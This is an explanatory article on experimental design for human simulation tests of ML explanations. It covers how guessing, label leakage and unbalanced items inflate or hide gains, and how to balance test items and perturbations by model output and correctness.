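# Controlling for guessing in human studies of whether explanations help people predict a model

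## How people are tested on predicting a model, and how guessing enters

A simulation test is an experiment in which people try to predict what a machine-learning model will output. Researchers use such tests to judge explanations of models. They show participants an explanation of how the model produces its outputs, collect predictions, and count how many match the model's outputs. If participants predict better with the explanation than without it, they have presumably learned something from it. But people can predict many models fairly well while knowing nothing about how they work, and a carelessly designed test will count their correct guesses as understanding.

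Most studies of this kind use a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran simulation tests that they describe as the first to guard against several kinds of guessing at once. One of their two classifiers labelled sentences from film reviews "positive" or "negative". The other used a row of personal data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each input has a true label, which is the correct answer, such as whether the reviewer liked the film. Model correctness is whether the model's output matches the true label. On data kept out of training, the review classifier was correct 80.93% of the time and the income classifier 83.49%.

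### Predicting a model and solving its task

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) define an explanation of an output as text or a picture that helps a person see how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. Their method, LIME, works on any classifier. For a piece of text, LIME deletes words at random to make many altered copies, records the model's output on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The person then sees a short list of words, each with a number showing how far it pushed the output towards one class or the other.

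One example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows why someone would want to predict a model rather than just trust its accuracy. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's list for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

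A person asked to predict the classifier, rather than to sort the posts by content, should watch for those stray words, especially in posts where the words and the content point to different labels. Yet someone who sorts by content without error will also match the classifier's output on 94 of 100 held-out posts. Only the other six posts distinguish someone who understands this classifier from someone who only understands religion.

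Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs on inputs whose outputs they have not seen. Researchers measure it as simulation accuracy, the share of test items on which the participant's prediction equals the model's output, whether or not that output is true. With n test items, and with pᵢ for the participant's prediction on item i and mᵢ for the model's output,

simulation accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[pᵢ = mᵢ],

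where 1[…] counts as 1 when the equality holds and as 0 when it fails. The true label, tᵢ, does not appear in the formula. But a participant who names the true label every time has pᵢ = tᵢ throughout, so their score becomes (1/n) × Σ 1[tᵢ = mᵢ], and that is the model's own accuracy on the test items. The better the model, the better this participant does.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) uses the same measure and compares the task to graduate admissions. An applicant studies past files and decisions to predict what the committee will decide on the next file, whether or not that decision is right. But if the committee is sensible, an applicant who judges merit well will predict most of its decisions without having learned anything about the committee.

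### The two simulation tests

Both of the tests now in use go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted something more exact than calling a model interpretable because it looked so, and they sorted possible evaluations by cost. In the most expensive kind, experts do their real work with the system, for example doctors making diagnoses. In the cheapest, nobody takes part, and the researcher computes a stand-in measure such as the size of a decision tree. Simulation tests fall in between, with lay participants and simplified tasks.

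In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim define it, people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, they receive an explanation, an input and an output, and must work out what change to the input would make the model give a different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed for "related variants". In Hase and Bansal's variant, the researchers edit the input themselves and ask participants to predict the model's output for the edited version, because collecting and judging participants' own edits does not scale well. An edited version of an input, with some of its words or values changed, is called a perturbation. Researchers still use "forward simulation" and "counterfactual simulation" in these senses, as the definitions in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) show.

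Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. A screening test checked that they understood the procedure and the kind of explanation they were about to see. The researchers compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule, such as that a certain word is present, under which the model will very probably repeat its output. Prototype shows the known example that is most similar to the input by the model's measure. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that turn the input into one with the opposite output. Composite combines the other four. Each participant began with one kind of explanation for one of the two datasets, and ten later repeated the tests with the other dataset and a different kind of explanation.

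The forward test ran as follows:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output, and without any explanation.
2. They put the examples away and predicted the model's output for new inputs, either 16 or 32 of them depending on how much time they had.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, which now carried explanations.
4. They put the examples away again and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs a second time.

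A pre/post design measures the same people before and after they see explanations. Hase and Bansal attribute any rise in simulation accuracy between the two rounds to the explanations, because the examples and the test inputs stay the same. Some participants reported that they struggled to remember what they had noticed in the 16 examples once those were out of sight. A forward test can therefore miss an explanation that people understood and then forgot.

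Researchers still run forward tests in much the same way. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw time-series plots overlaid with a coloured heatmap and predicted whether an AI would answer "Class A" or "Class B". They were shown the AI's answer after each prediction during training, but not during the test.

The counterfactual test has no separate learning phase. Hase and Bansal's participants worked through the same 32 inputs (or 16 when time was short) in each of two rounds. For each input, they saw the original, its true label, the model's output for it, and a perturbed version of it, and they predicted the model's output for the perturbed version. The only change in the second round was that they also saw an explanation of the model's output for each original input.

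One item from the study began "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". Its true label was positive, and the model had output "negative". In the perturbation, "crass" replaced "cynical" and "deliberate" replaced "serious". LIME listed five words of the original:

| Part of the LIME display | Weight |
|---|---|
| look | 0.15 |
| best | 0.10 |
| teenagers | −0.08 |
| they | −0.12 |
| cynical | −0.18 |
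| Sum of the weights | −0.13 |
| Baseline | 0.54 |
| Total evidence for "positive" | 0.41 |

A participant can reason from these weights but still has to decide what the output will be. Without "cynical" and its −0.18, the total would rise to 0.59, which is above one half and so positive. However, "crass" has replaced it, and if "crass" counts against a film about as much as "cynical" does, the total stays near 0.41 and the output stays negative. "Serious" is not on the list, so replacing it probably matters little, unless the new word, "deliberate", has a weight of its own.

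### What guessing scores

A guessing strategy is a rule for answering that uses no knowledge of how the model works. To see how well such rules can do, take an invented test of 100 film reviews. The model's output is right on 80 of them and is "positive" on 70. Suppose also that its 20 errors split evenly between the two classes. Then the items fall out like this:

| | True label positive | True label negative | Total |
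|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs "positive" | 60 true positives | 10 false positives | 70 |
| Model outputs "negative" | 10 false negatives | 20 true negatives | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A participant who answers "positive" for all hundred reviews scores 70% without needing to read them. One who reads them and gives the true label each time matches the model on the 60 true positives and the 20 true negatives, scoring 80%. Neither has learned anything about the model. Suppose a third participant also starts from the true label, but has learned from explanations to predict a quarter of the model's errors, with no false alarms. That participant scores 85%, which is only five points more than reading alone achieves, and a small study could easily miss a difference of that size.

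Participants can also score well on the counterfactual test by following a simple rule. If 90 out of 100 perturbations leave the model's output unchanged, a participant who always answers "same as before" scores 90%. In any test that lets people skip items, a participant who answers only the 20 reviews out of 100 they feel sure of, and gets those right, can report a score of 100% despite predicting only 20 of the 100 outputs. Describing this result requires both coverage, the share of items the participant chooses to answer (here 20%), and precision, the share of those answers that are right (here 100%).

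These figures are realistic. On an ordinary sample of reviews, a participant who always gave the true label would have matched Hase and Bansal's review classifier about 81% of the time. That strategy would not have scored as high on their test items, where the best average for reviews with any kind of explanation was 66.47%, according to the slides from their conference talk. An earlier paper, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), asked people to predict when a model that answers questions about pictures would be right. A participant who always said that it would be right could have scored 58.29%.

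People also follow these rules without meaning to game the test. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) had 41 people predict which of two labels an image classifier had given to each of 89 pictures. One of the two was always the true label. The researchers had picked the pictures so that the classifier was wrong on 59 of them, but participants who saw no explanations still chose the true label in 73% of trials. Choosing it every time would have matched the classifier on 30 pictures, or 34%. Yang and colleagues conclude that people who know nothing else about an AI assume it would make the same judgments they would. That assumption is reasonable for most classifiers on most inputs, so people who make it score well in an ordinary test.

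The same study shows how much a measured gain can depend on the choice of items. A second group of 46 people saw the pictures with heatmaps of the regions that most influenced the classifier. Compared with the first group, they agreed with the classifier about 14 percentage points more often on the pictures it got wrong and about 3 points less often on those it got right. The average gain over all 89 pictures was about 8 points. If both effects stayed the same on a set where the classifier was right 80% of the time, the average gain would be 0.2 × 14 − 0.8 × 3, or 0.4 points, and the researchers would have reported that heatmaps had no effect.

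Guessing can inflate a gain as well as hide one. Suppose an explanation highlights "poorly acted" in a long review. A participant who had missed the phrase now changes their answer to "negative", which matches the model's answer in four cases out of five. Their simulation accuracy rises because the highlighting helped them read the review. If participants can score well by naming the true label, researchers can't distinguish this gain from one that comes from understanding the model better.

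Telling participants to predict the model does not necessarily stop them from guessing. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 participants saw a "robot" (a language model) answer a yes/no question and then predicted its answer to an altered version. They were explicitly told to predict the robot's answer and set aside their own beliefs. Their written reasons showed that many simply repeated the robot's first answer, which worked so well for slight alterations that explanations could add little. Instructions can change what participants try to predict, but they give no information about the model. Until participants have some, their best guess is still the model's first answer or the true label. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language models standing in for human participants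 also rely mainly on solving the task themselves.

Abstract classes are more useful because a participant choosing between "Class A" and "Class B" for a time-series plot has no opinion about the right answer, at least at the start. But few models that people care about use meaningless classes, and a researcher studying whether explanations help with film reviews or incomes has to deal with participants who can judge a review or guess an income themselves.

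### When the explanation gives away the answer

A participant can also be right because of label leakage, which is when the explanation reveals the output they are supposed to predict, so they need no understanding to get it right. For example, LIME's display for the review about teenage boys ends in 0.41, an estimate of the probability that the model outputs "positive". If the task had been forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, the explanation would have appeared next to the input in question. A participant could then have skipped the word list, seen that 0.41 is less than one half, and written "negative". The Prototype display would also have leaked the label, because it includes a score for the predicted class.

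Hase and Bansal count three earlier studies, including one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, that used the same items for explaining and for predicting. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed how confident the model was in its five most likely answers, they left out the answers themselves. But it is hard to hide the output completely, because the explanation can also reveal it. Ribeiro and colleagues coloured words green when they counted towards "Christianity" and magenta when they counted towards "Atheism", so a mostly green post reveals the model's answer even without a number underneath. Pruthi and colleagues give an extreme example, an explanation that highlights the first word of the input whenever the output is one class and the second word whenever it is the other. This explanation contains no reasons, yet anyone who notices the pattern will predict perfectly.

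Researchers also cannot simply discard the explanations that leak the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied human-written explanations for the answers in two collections, one of commonsense questions and one of sentence pairs. They tested whether a language model could recover the answer from the explanation alone. It could for about 85% of the explanations in the first collection and about 97% in the second. Hase and colleagues do not consider this a fault. People usually reveal an answer when they give reasons for it, so a rule against leaking would exclude nearly every explanation worth testing.

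The remedy is to keep explained items and tested items separate. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, explanations accompany only the 16 examples, whose outputs participants already know, so leakage about those outputs does no harm. The new inputs have no explanations. To predict better on them, a participant has to learn something general from the explanations, such as a word that the model gives a lot of weight or a kind of sentence it gets wrong, and apply it. Pruthi and colleagues also allow no explanations at test time in their automated version.

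In practice, people read an explanation together with the case it explains, so the separated test is artificial. Some explanations may work only when read that way. Hase and Bansal suspect this of their Prototype method, which helped in the counterfactual test but not in the forward one. But a doctor who can see the explanation of a diagnosis can also see the diagnosis, and gains nothing by predicting it. It would help the doctor to predict what the system will do with the next patient, and the separated test measures something close to that, though it demands a lot of memory.

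The counterfactual test avoids the memory problem because participants can see explanations while they predict. They predict the model's output for a perturbed version of an input, while the explanation is about the original input. At most, the explanation reveals the output for the original, which participants in both rounds see anyway.

This protection has gaps, because Decision Boundary explanations show edited inputs of their own and state which side of the boundary the model's output falls on for each. For a review that began "A bittersweet film", one displayed edit replaced "bittersweet" with "sappy", and the model's output was negative. The test item replaced the same word with "teary", along with some other changes, and its output was also negative, so copying the displayed answer would have worked. The similar edit does not seem to have helped here, since only 7 of 13 responses to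 the item were right after explanations and no method improved on its first round. But if the displayed edit had been identical to the test edit, participants would have seen the answer. A designer who uses such explanations should compare the two sets of edits and drop any test item that appears in its own explanation.

Free-text explanations are harder to keep from giving away the answer. Hong and Roth found that participants did best when the altered question touched on something the robot's explanation had mentioned, so that they could pick out the phrase and apply it. This is how an explanation should help if the phrase states a criterion the model goes on to use, but if the phrase happens to settle the altered question by itself, a correct prediction shows only that the participant understood the text. There is no sharp line between these cases, so the practical course is to have someone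 check each explanation against its test item before the study starts.

Separation addresses leakage, but guessing requires four more controls, applied in roughly this order. The designer first chooses balanced test items, with true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives equally frequent, so that "always positive" and "name the true label" each score 50%. For a counterfactual test, the designer samples perturbations so that half change the model's output, which means "same as before" also scores 50%. The designer then writes forced prediction into the instructions, requiring participants to answer every item with no "I don't know", so that nobody can improve their score by skipping the hard ones. Finally, the designer measures simulation accuracy before anyone sees an explanation, as a baseline for measuring any gain.

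## Balancing test items by model output and correctness

A designer can take away the advantage of knowing the true label before recruiting anyone, by choosing which items go into the test.

### Drawing the four cells

For a classifier with two classes, the procedure is short:

1. Run the model on labelled data that it did not see in training, and record its output next to each true label.
2. Sort the items into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A false positive is an item that the model wrongly labels "positive", and a false negative is one that it wrongly labels "negative".
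3. Draw the same number of items at random from each of the four cells. A test of 32 items takes eight from each.
4. Shuffle the items, so that their order gives nothing away.

Hase and Bansal balanced their test inputs in this way. Their talk slides describe balancing by model correctness and by model output. A study designer needs both, and the table shows why by comparing four ways of drawing items from the previous section's invented test of 100 film reviews.

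| Items drawn | True pos. | False pos. | False neg. | True neg. | Score for "always positive" | Score for naming the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 70% | 80% |
| Outputs balanced only | 18 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 50% | 76% |
| Correctness balanced only | 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Four equal cells | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |

With four equal cells, the model outputs "positive" on half of the items whose true label is positive and half of those whose true label is negative, so knowing the true label gives no information about the output. Any rule that predicts the output from the true label alone scores 50% on average, including always guessing the opposite of the true label.

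The smallest cell limits the size of the test. Hase and Bansal set aside a fifth of their 10,662 reviews for testing, or about 2,130. At 80.93% accuracy, the model makes roughly 400 errors on these, which is plenty. A classifier with 99% accuracy would make only about 21, and even if these were split almost evenly between the two outputs, a balanced test could have at most ten items per cell. More labelled data would solve this. Harder data would also produce more errors, but participants would then be predicting the model on inputs it rarely receives.

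It also makes sense to balance the examples participants learn from. Sixteen ordinary reviews would include about three of the classifier's errors, and it is hard to notice a pattern in so few. Hase and Bansal seem to have balanced theirs, since participants rated 464 explanations of correct outputs and 468 of incorrect ones for the reviews, and 391 and 394 for the income data.

Some tests only need balanced outputs. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the simulated AI labeled a curve "Class A" if it contained a certain peak and "Class B" if it contained a certain valley. The AI made no errors, and the curves had no separate true label that participants could name instead of predicting its output. With equal numbers of the two classes, a guesser would therefore average 50%. Participants with the least accurate heatmaps averaged 52.5%.

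### What knowing the true label is worth

Participants do not always know the true label, of course. Let c be the probability that the model is right about an item and a the probability that the participant is right about its true label. Suppose that the two are independent and that the participant always answers with what they take to be the true label. With two classes, the prediction equals the model's output when both are right, which has probability ca, or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − c)(1 − a). So

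match rate = ca + (1 − c)(1 − a).

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses the same expression for how often two unrelated observers would both be right or both be wrong by chance. For a model with c = 0.81 and a participant with a = 0.9, it gives 0.729 + 0.019, or about 75%.

The formula can also be written as 0.5 + 2(c − 0.5)(a − 0.5). With c = 0.81, each extra percentage point of skill at the task adds 0.62 points to simulation accuracy. An explanation that only helps people read, raising a from 0.8 to 0.9, would raise simulation accuracy from 68.6% to 74.8%. With c = 0.5, the second term is zero, so better reading doesn't change simulation accuracy, which stays at 50% as long as the independence assumption holds.

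### Errors that people and models share

It often fails, because some items are hard for everyone. A sarcastic review may mislead both the classifier and the reader, and the reader then predicts the model's error by making the same one. To allow for this, let a₁ be the share of items on which participants know the true label among those the model gets right, and a₀ the same share among those it gets wrong. The match rate becomes ca₁ + (1 − c)(1 − a₀), and on balanced items it is

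balanced score = 0.5 + (a₁ − a₀)/2.

If participants correctly label 95% of the items the model gets right but only 60% of those it gets wrong, their labels match the model's on 95% of the first group and 40% of the second. They therefore score 67.5% with no insight into the model.

Mistakes in the labels have the same effect, and balancing makes it worse. Suppose 3 in every 100 labels are wrong and the model's output is the sensible reading for each of those items. The designer will count all three as model errors. If the model has 19 apparent errors per 100 items, about 16% of the "errors" in the balanced set will be items the model got right, and any careful reader will predict its output on them. Someone should reread the sampled errors before the study and remove items with doubtful labels.

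How often people and models share errors depends on the task. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, where agreement means that both observers are right or both are wrong. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible, or (observed − expected)/(1 − expected). Two unrelated observers would have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. People agreed fairly well with one another about which images were hard, but kappa between people and image-recognition networks was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those that vision models usually train on, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models.

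On balanced items the expected agreement is 0.5, so kappa equals a₁ − a₀. If kappa values of 0.15 to 0.45 held on a balanced two-class test, people who only named the true label would score between 57.5% and 72.5%. This is a rough guide, since the image studies offered more than two categories. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that this kappa counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ.

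Hase and Bansal's participants also scored well above 50% before seeing any explanations, averaging 69.71% in the forward test across both datasets. If they had only been naming true labels, a₁ − a₀ would have to be about 0.39 to explain this score. That is possible, but they had also studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and may have learned something about the model from them. Some language models that Poché and colleagues tested also exceeded 70% on correctness-balanced items without explanations or examples.

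A designer has to measure a baseline even when the items are balanced, because real participants may start much higher than 50%, which is the score of a guesser whose errors are unrelated to the model's. Hase and Bansal's slides show their best result for the income data, 81.99% with LIME, beside a baseline of 50%, which suggests a gain of 32 points. But participants averaged 70.74% on that data without explanations, so the gain was 11.25 points.

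Subtracting a baseline removes the effect of shared errors only if a₁ − a₀ stays the same in both rounds. That difference may change if the explanation appears beside the item to be predicted. A heatmap over a misleading phrase could lead some readers to make the model's mistake themselves, so that a₀ falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and the balanced score rises from 67.5% to 72.5%. The score would rise even though these readers think the model is right and don't know they have predicted an error. Showing explanations only for items outside the test, as in Hase and Bansal's forward test, prevents this.

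### More than two classes

When there are more classes, two people who are both wrong need not give the same answer. Goel and colleagues handle this by assuming that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. With K options, the match rate for a participant who names the true label as best they can is then

ca + (1 − c)(1 − a)/(K − 1).

For K = 2 this is the earlier formula. For K = 4, choosing items so that the model is right on half of them no longer cancels out skill at the task. A participant with a = 0.6 scores 36.7% and one with a = 0.9 scores 46.7%, so an explanation can raise scores by ten points even if it only improves people's reading.

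The score does not depend on a when c = 1/K. With four classes, the model should be right on a quarter of the items, with its errors spread evenly over the other three classes. The designer then draws equally from all 16 combinations of true label and output, so participants score 25% whether they always give the same answer or always give the true label. This works for three or four classes if the model makes every possible error between them, but not for a classifier of 200 bird species, because nearly all of its 40,000 combinations have no items.

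With many classes, offering two options per item is easier. One is always the true label. The other is the model's output if the model was wrong, or a wrong class to which it gave a relatively high probability if it was right. If half of the items are of each kind, always choosing the true label scores 50% and the two-class arithmetic applies again. The wrong options must be equally plausible in both halves. If an implausible alternative, such as "penguin" for "sparrow", appears only when the model was right, participants will soon notice and can use the pattern to guess the model's output.

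A researcher who keeps all the options should at least report how often participants picked the true class, separately for items the model got right and wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) does this for a pilot study in which 33 people saw a photograph of a bird with four explanations, each for a different species. The researchers counted a choice as successful simulation when it matched the model's prediction. But they had asked participants to pick the explanation for the bird's true species, and had warned them that the model might predict a different one. Participants were not trying to predict the model, so a match could occur because they and the model had each tried independently to identify the bird.

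### Telling participants about the balance

Hase and Bansal told participants about the balancing and used their screening test to check that they had understood it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) give a good argument for telling participants in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, though a designer might worry that it gives too much away. They argue that an experiment can show people's decisions to be flawed only if it gave them enough information to work out the best decision. Only 10 of 39 studies that claimed to find such flaws had provided that information. Participants need to know, among other things, the prior, which is how common each outcome is before they look at a particular case. Hullman and colleagues use "prior loss" for the loss in performance that comes from starting with a different prior than the researchers'.

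In a simulation test, prior loss can hide real learning. Suppose two participants have learned from the explanations that the word "but" is three times as common in reviews the model gets wrong as in reviews it gets right, and both then see a review that contains it. The first believes that the model is right 81% of the time, so they put the odds of an error at 3 × 19 to 81, or about 41%, and sensibly predict that the model will give the true label. The second knows that the model gets half of the test items wrong, so they put the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%, and predict an error. The first participant understands the model as well as the second but gets no credit for it, because they were not told that this test contains an unusual number of errors.

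People who are not told how often the model is right will probably assume that it is mostly right, as the participants in Yang and colleagues' picture study did. They may revise that assumption as they go along, and research on visual search gives some idea of how. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for a target that was present either in about half of the displays or in at most 30% of them. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The shift in how much evidence they demanded was larger when they heard after every trial whether they had been right.

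It seems likely that people would treat model errors in a similar way, although predicting a classifier is a different task from looking for an object. Participants who aren't told that errors are common would gradually discover it if they get feedback, and more slowly or not at all if they don't. In a pre/post design, participants who work out the balance during the first round will do better in the second, regardless of the explanations. Telling everyone the balance at the start avoids this.

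Participants who are told that the model gets half the items wrong can also misuse this information. They can predict errors on the half that looks harder and give the true labels for the rest. If the model makes 16 errors on a 32-item test, and 11 of them fall in the harder half, a participant who knows all the true labels and follows this rule will match the model on 11 items in each half, or 69% of the test. The participant can do this by assuming that models fail on hard items, without knowing how this model behaves.

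People seem to make that assumption. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate when it made errors on easy tasks than when it made them on hard ones. The assumption is also often true, which is why the tactic works.

A pilot study can reduce the problem. A separate group of people labels the candidate items without seeing the model's outputs, and the designer then chooses items so that this group is equally accurate in all four cells. This makes a₁ and a₀ about equal, which also deals with shared errors, and it makes difficulty a poor clue to where the model fails. However, it excludes many of the model's more typical failures. If that loss seems too great, the designer can rely on the measured baseline instead, provided that participants know about the balance in both rounds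 and so can use the tactic in both.

Exact quotas can also give away answers, though this is a smaller problem. A participant who knows that exactly 16 of 32 outputs are "positive", and who is told the model's output after each item, can work out the last output by counting, before seeing the item. Withholding feedback during the test prevents this. If feedback is necessary, the designer can choose each item's cell at random, with equal probability for each of the four cells, and tell participants that about half of the outputs are "positive".

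The instructions should say that the model is wrong on 16 of the 32 test items and outputs "positive" on 16. Hullman and colleagues recommend presenting such information as frequencies and asking participants what they expect, to check that they have taken it in. A suitable screening question is "How many of the 32 items would you predict correctly if you always gave the true label?" The learning examples should have the same balance, because participants who have just seen the model get 13 out of 16 right have reason to doubt that it is wrong on half the test items.

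### Returning to natural frequencies

Balanced sets do not reflect real use. Nobody would deploy a two-class model that is wrong half the time, and a gain on such a set may not carry over to a model that is right four times out of five. Researchers accept this for practical reasons. For example, *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) describes a study of video recognition in which the designers deliberately showed the system's errors more often than they would normally occur, so that every participant would see some.

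Balanced data can also answer questions about ordinary use if the researchers report simulation accuracy for each cell. To reweight the scores, multiply the accuracy in each cell by that cell's share of ordinary items and add up the results:

reweighted score = Σ (natural share of cell × accuracy in cell).

For the invented film reviews the shares are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. If only model correctness matters, two groups are enough. Here is a case in which explanations help people where the model is wrong and slightly mislead them where it is right:

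| | Before explanations | After explanations | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the model is wrong | 45% | 60% | +15 |
| Accuracy where the model is right | 80% | 75% | −5 |
| Balanced score | 62.5% | 67.5% | +5 |
| Reweighted score, model 81% accurate | 73.35% | 72.15% | −1.2 |

The last row is 0.19 × 45 + 0.81 × 80 before explanations and 0.19 × 60 + 0.81 × 75 after. With these scores, explanations raise the reweighted score if the model is right less than 75% of the time and lower it if the model is right more often.

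The balanced score is the right one for testing whether people learned to tell where the model departs from the true label, because naming the true label more often can't change it. To estimate whether users will predict more of the model's outputs in everyday work, researchers should use the reweighted score, which shows no improvement in this example. Users who knew the true label could score 81% by always naming it, which is higher than both reweighted scores, so the reweighted score is a poor measure of understanding.

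Neither number is enough for many practical decisions, because some mistakes do more harm than others. In this example, the explanations lead users to foresee 2.85 more of the model's errors per 100 ordinary items, but also to mispredict 4.05 more of its correct outputs. If failing to foresee an error does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as mispredicting a correct output, the explanations are worth having despite the lower reweighted score. Readers can do this calculation only if the study reports accuracy separately for the items the model got right and those it got wrong.

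Reweighting assumes that people would have the same accuracy in each cell if errors were rare, which the visual search research puts in doubt. Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that people would predict fewer errors, and so do worse where the model is wrong and better where it is right. This could reverse the conclusion. Suppose participants know the true labels, so that each prediction amounts to a judgement about whether the model has erred. In the standard model of such judgements, with two normal distributions of equal spread, the ability to tell errors from correct outputs (d′) rises from 0.72 to 0.93 in the example. If participants then adjusted perfectly to an error rate of 19%, they would correctly predict about 81.2% of ordinary outputs before explanations and 81.9% after, a small gain instead of a small loss.

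People are unlikely to adjust perfectly, and Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies exaggerate the shift. Still, the reweighted score is best read as a forecast for users who still expect errors half the time. If the decision depends on everyday performance, the researchers should add a block of items at natural frequencies, tell participants that the error rate has changed, and measure performance on that block.

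## Sampling edited inputs so that half change the model's output

On a counterfactual test, someone who always answers "same as before" is right whenever an edit leaves the model's output unchanged, which small random edits usually do. A two-class model computes a score for each input and outputs "positive" when the score is above a threshold, so an edit changes the output only if it moves the score across that threshold. LIME's estimate for the review about teenage boys was 0.41, close enough to one half that removing the word "cynical" could have moved it across. For a review at 0.91, removing a word of the same weight would fall far short, and most words weigh less than that.

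To fill half of the test with changed outputs, the designer therefore has to search for edits that carry the score across.

### Searching for an edit with the required output

Hase and Bansal made each edited input in four steps:

1. Decide at random, with equal probability, whether the edited version should keep the model's output or change it.
2. Generate 10,000 random edited versions of the input.
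3. Run the model on all of them.
4. Pick one at random from those that have the required output.

For the income data, step 2 changes one to three features of a person's record. The program picks the number of edits, the features and the new values at random, except that each new value must differ from the old one.

For the reviews, the program replaces words with their neighbours in an embedding space, in which each word is a point and words used in similar contexts lie close together. It is more likely to pick closer neighbours. It replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions, and any one word is less likely to change in a longer sentence. The version used in the test has at most five replaced words "if possible". A swap can reverse a review's meaning, because even opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts and so can be neighbours.

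The large number of samples helps find rare edits that change the output. If one edit in 1,000 changes it, 10,000 samples will contain about ten such edits, and the chance of finding none is roughly 1 in 20,000. If only one edit in 10,000 changes it, the search finds none about 37% of the time.

If no sampled edit changes the output for some originals, using unchanged versions in their place upsets the even split. Suppose this happens for a tenth of the originals. Half of those were meant to have a changed version, so 5% of the items switch from "changed" to "same", and always answering "same as before" scores 55%. These are also the inputs on which the model's confidence is highest, so participants could do well by answering "same" whenever a review is emphatic. Allowing bigger edits for these originals creates another clue, because the biggest edits would then appear only where the output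 changed. It is better to check at the outset that every original has at least one edit that changes the output and one that doesn't, and to drop the originals that lack either. The study should report how many were dropped, since the remaining inputs will lie closer to the model's threshold than ordinary ones.

### An even chance or an exact half

Giving each item a 50% chance of changing the model's output does not guarantee an even split. Over 32 items, the number of unchanged outputs has a standard deviation of √(32 × ¼), or about 2.8. In about 95% of tests, that number lies between 11 and 21, so a participant who always answers "same as before" would score between 34% and 66%. Hase and Bansal gave the same items to everyone who worked on a given dataset, and in a study like that, recruiting more people does not correct an uneven split.

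If all participants see the same items, an exact quota of 16 changed and 16 unchanged is safer than drawing each item independently, provided that participants get no feedback during the test. If each participant gets a fresh sample, the imbalances from independent draws even out across participants.

Half of the outputs should also change within each of four groups of originals (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives). Otherwise, all 16 changed outputs in a test could belong to originals the model got wrong, and all 16 unchanged outputs to originals it got right. With two classes, a wrong output that changes becomes the original's true label, so a participant who always gave that label would score 100%. If each group instead has four changed and four unchanged outputs, that participant scores 50%, as does one who always answers "positive".

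### What the size of an edit gives away

Larger edits change the output more often, and participants can see how large an edit is. Take an invented model for which edits to one, two and three features are equally common and change the output 1%, 5% and 12% of the time. Overall, 6% of edits change the output, so "same as before" would score 94% on an ordinary sample. Sampling half changed and half unchanged outputs brings that down to 50% but leaves the two halves looking different:

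| Number of edits | Chance of changing the output | Share of the changed half | Share of the unchanged half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.6% | 35.1% |
| 2 | 5% | 27.8% | 33.7% |
| 3 | 12% | 66.7% | 31.2% |

A participant can score about 68% overall just by counting edits. Someone who answers "changed" when an input has three edits and "same" when it has one or two is right on 66.7% of the changed half and 68.8% of the unchanged half.

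Hase and Bansal's procedure for tables draws one to three edits this way, and they don't describe matching the number of edits across the two halves. Their participants averaged 63.13% on the counterfactual test before they saw explanations, and the number of edits may account for some of the 13 points above chance. Because the same items appear in both rounds, such a clue mostly raises the baseline and leaves less room for explanations to help. It produces a false gain only if people work it out during the first round and use it in the second.

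The designer can fix this by matching the half that changes the output with the half that doesn't. In the invented case, the designer would choose the number of edits first, then whether the output should change, and then look for a version that fits both. The halves should also match in fluency, because forcing a change may take odder words, and in the position of the edits, in case edits near the start of a text affect the output more. A practical way to match all three is to prepare two edited versions of every original, one that changes the output and one that doesn't, with the same number of edits in similar places and similar fluency scores from a language model. The designer then uses whichever version the quota requires.

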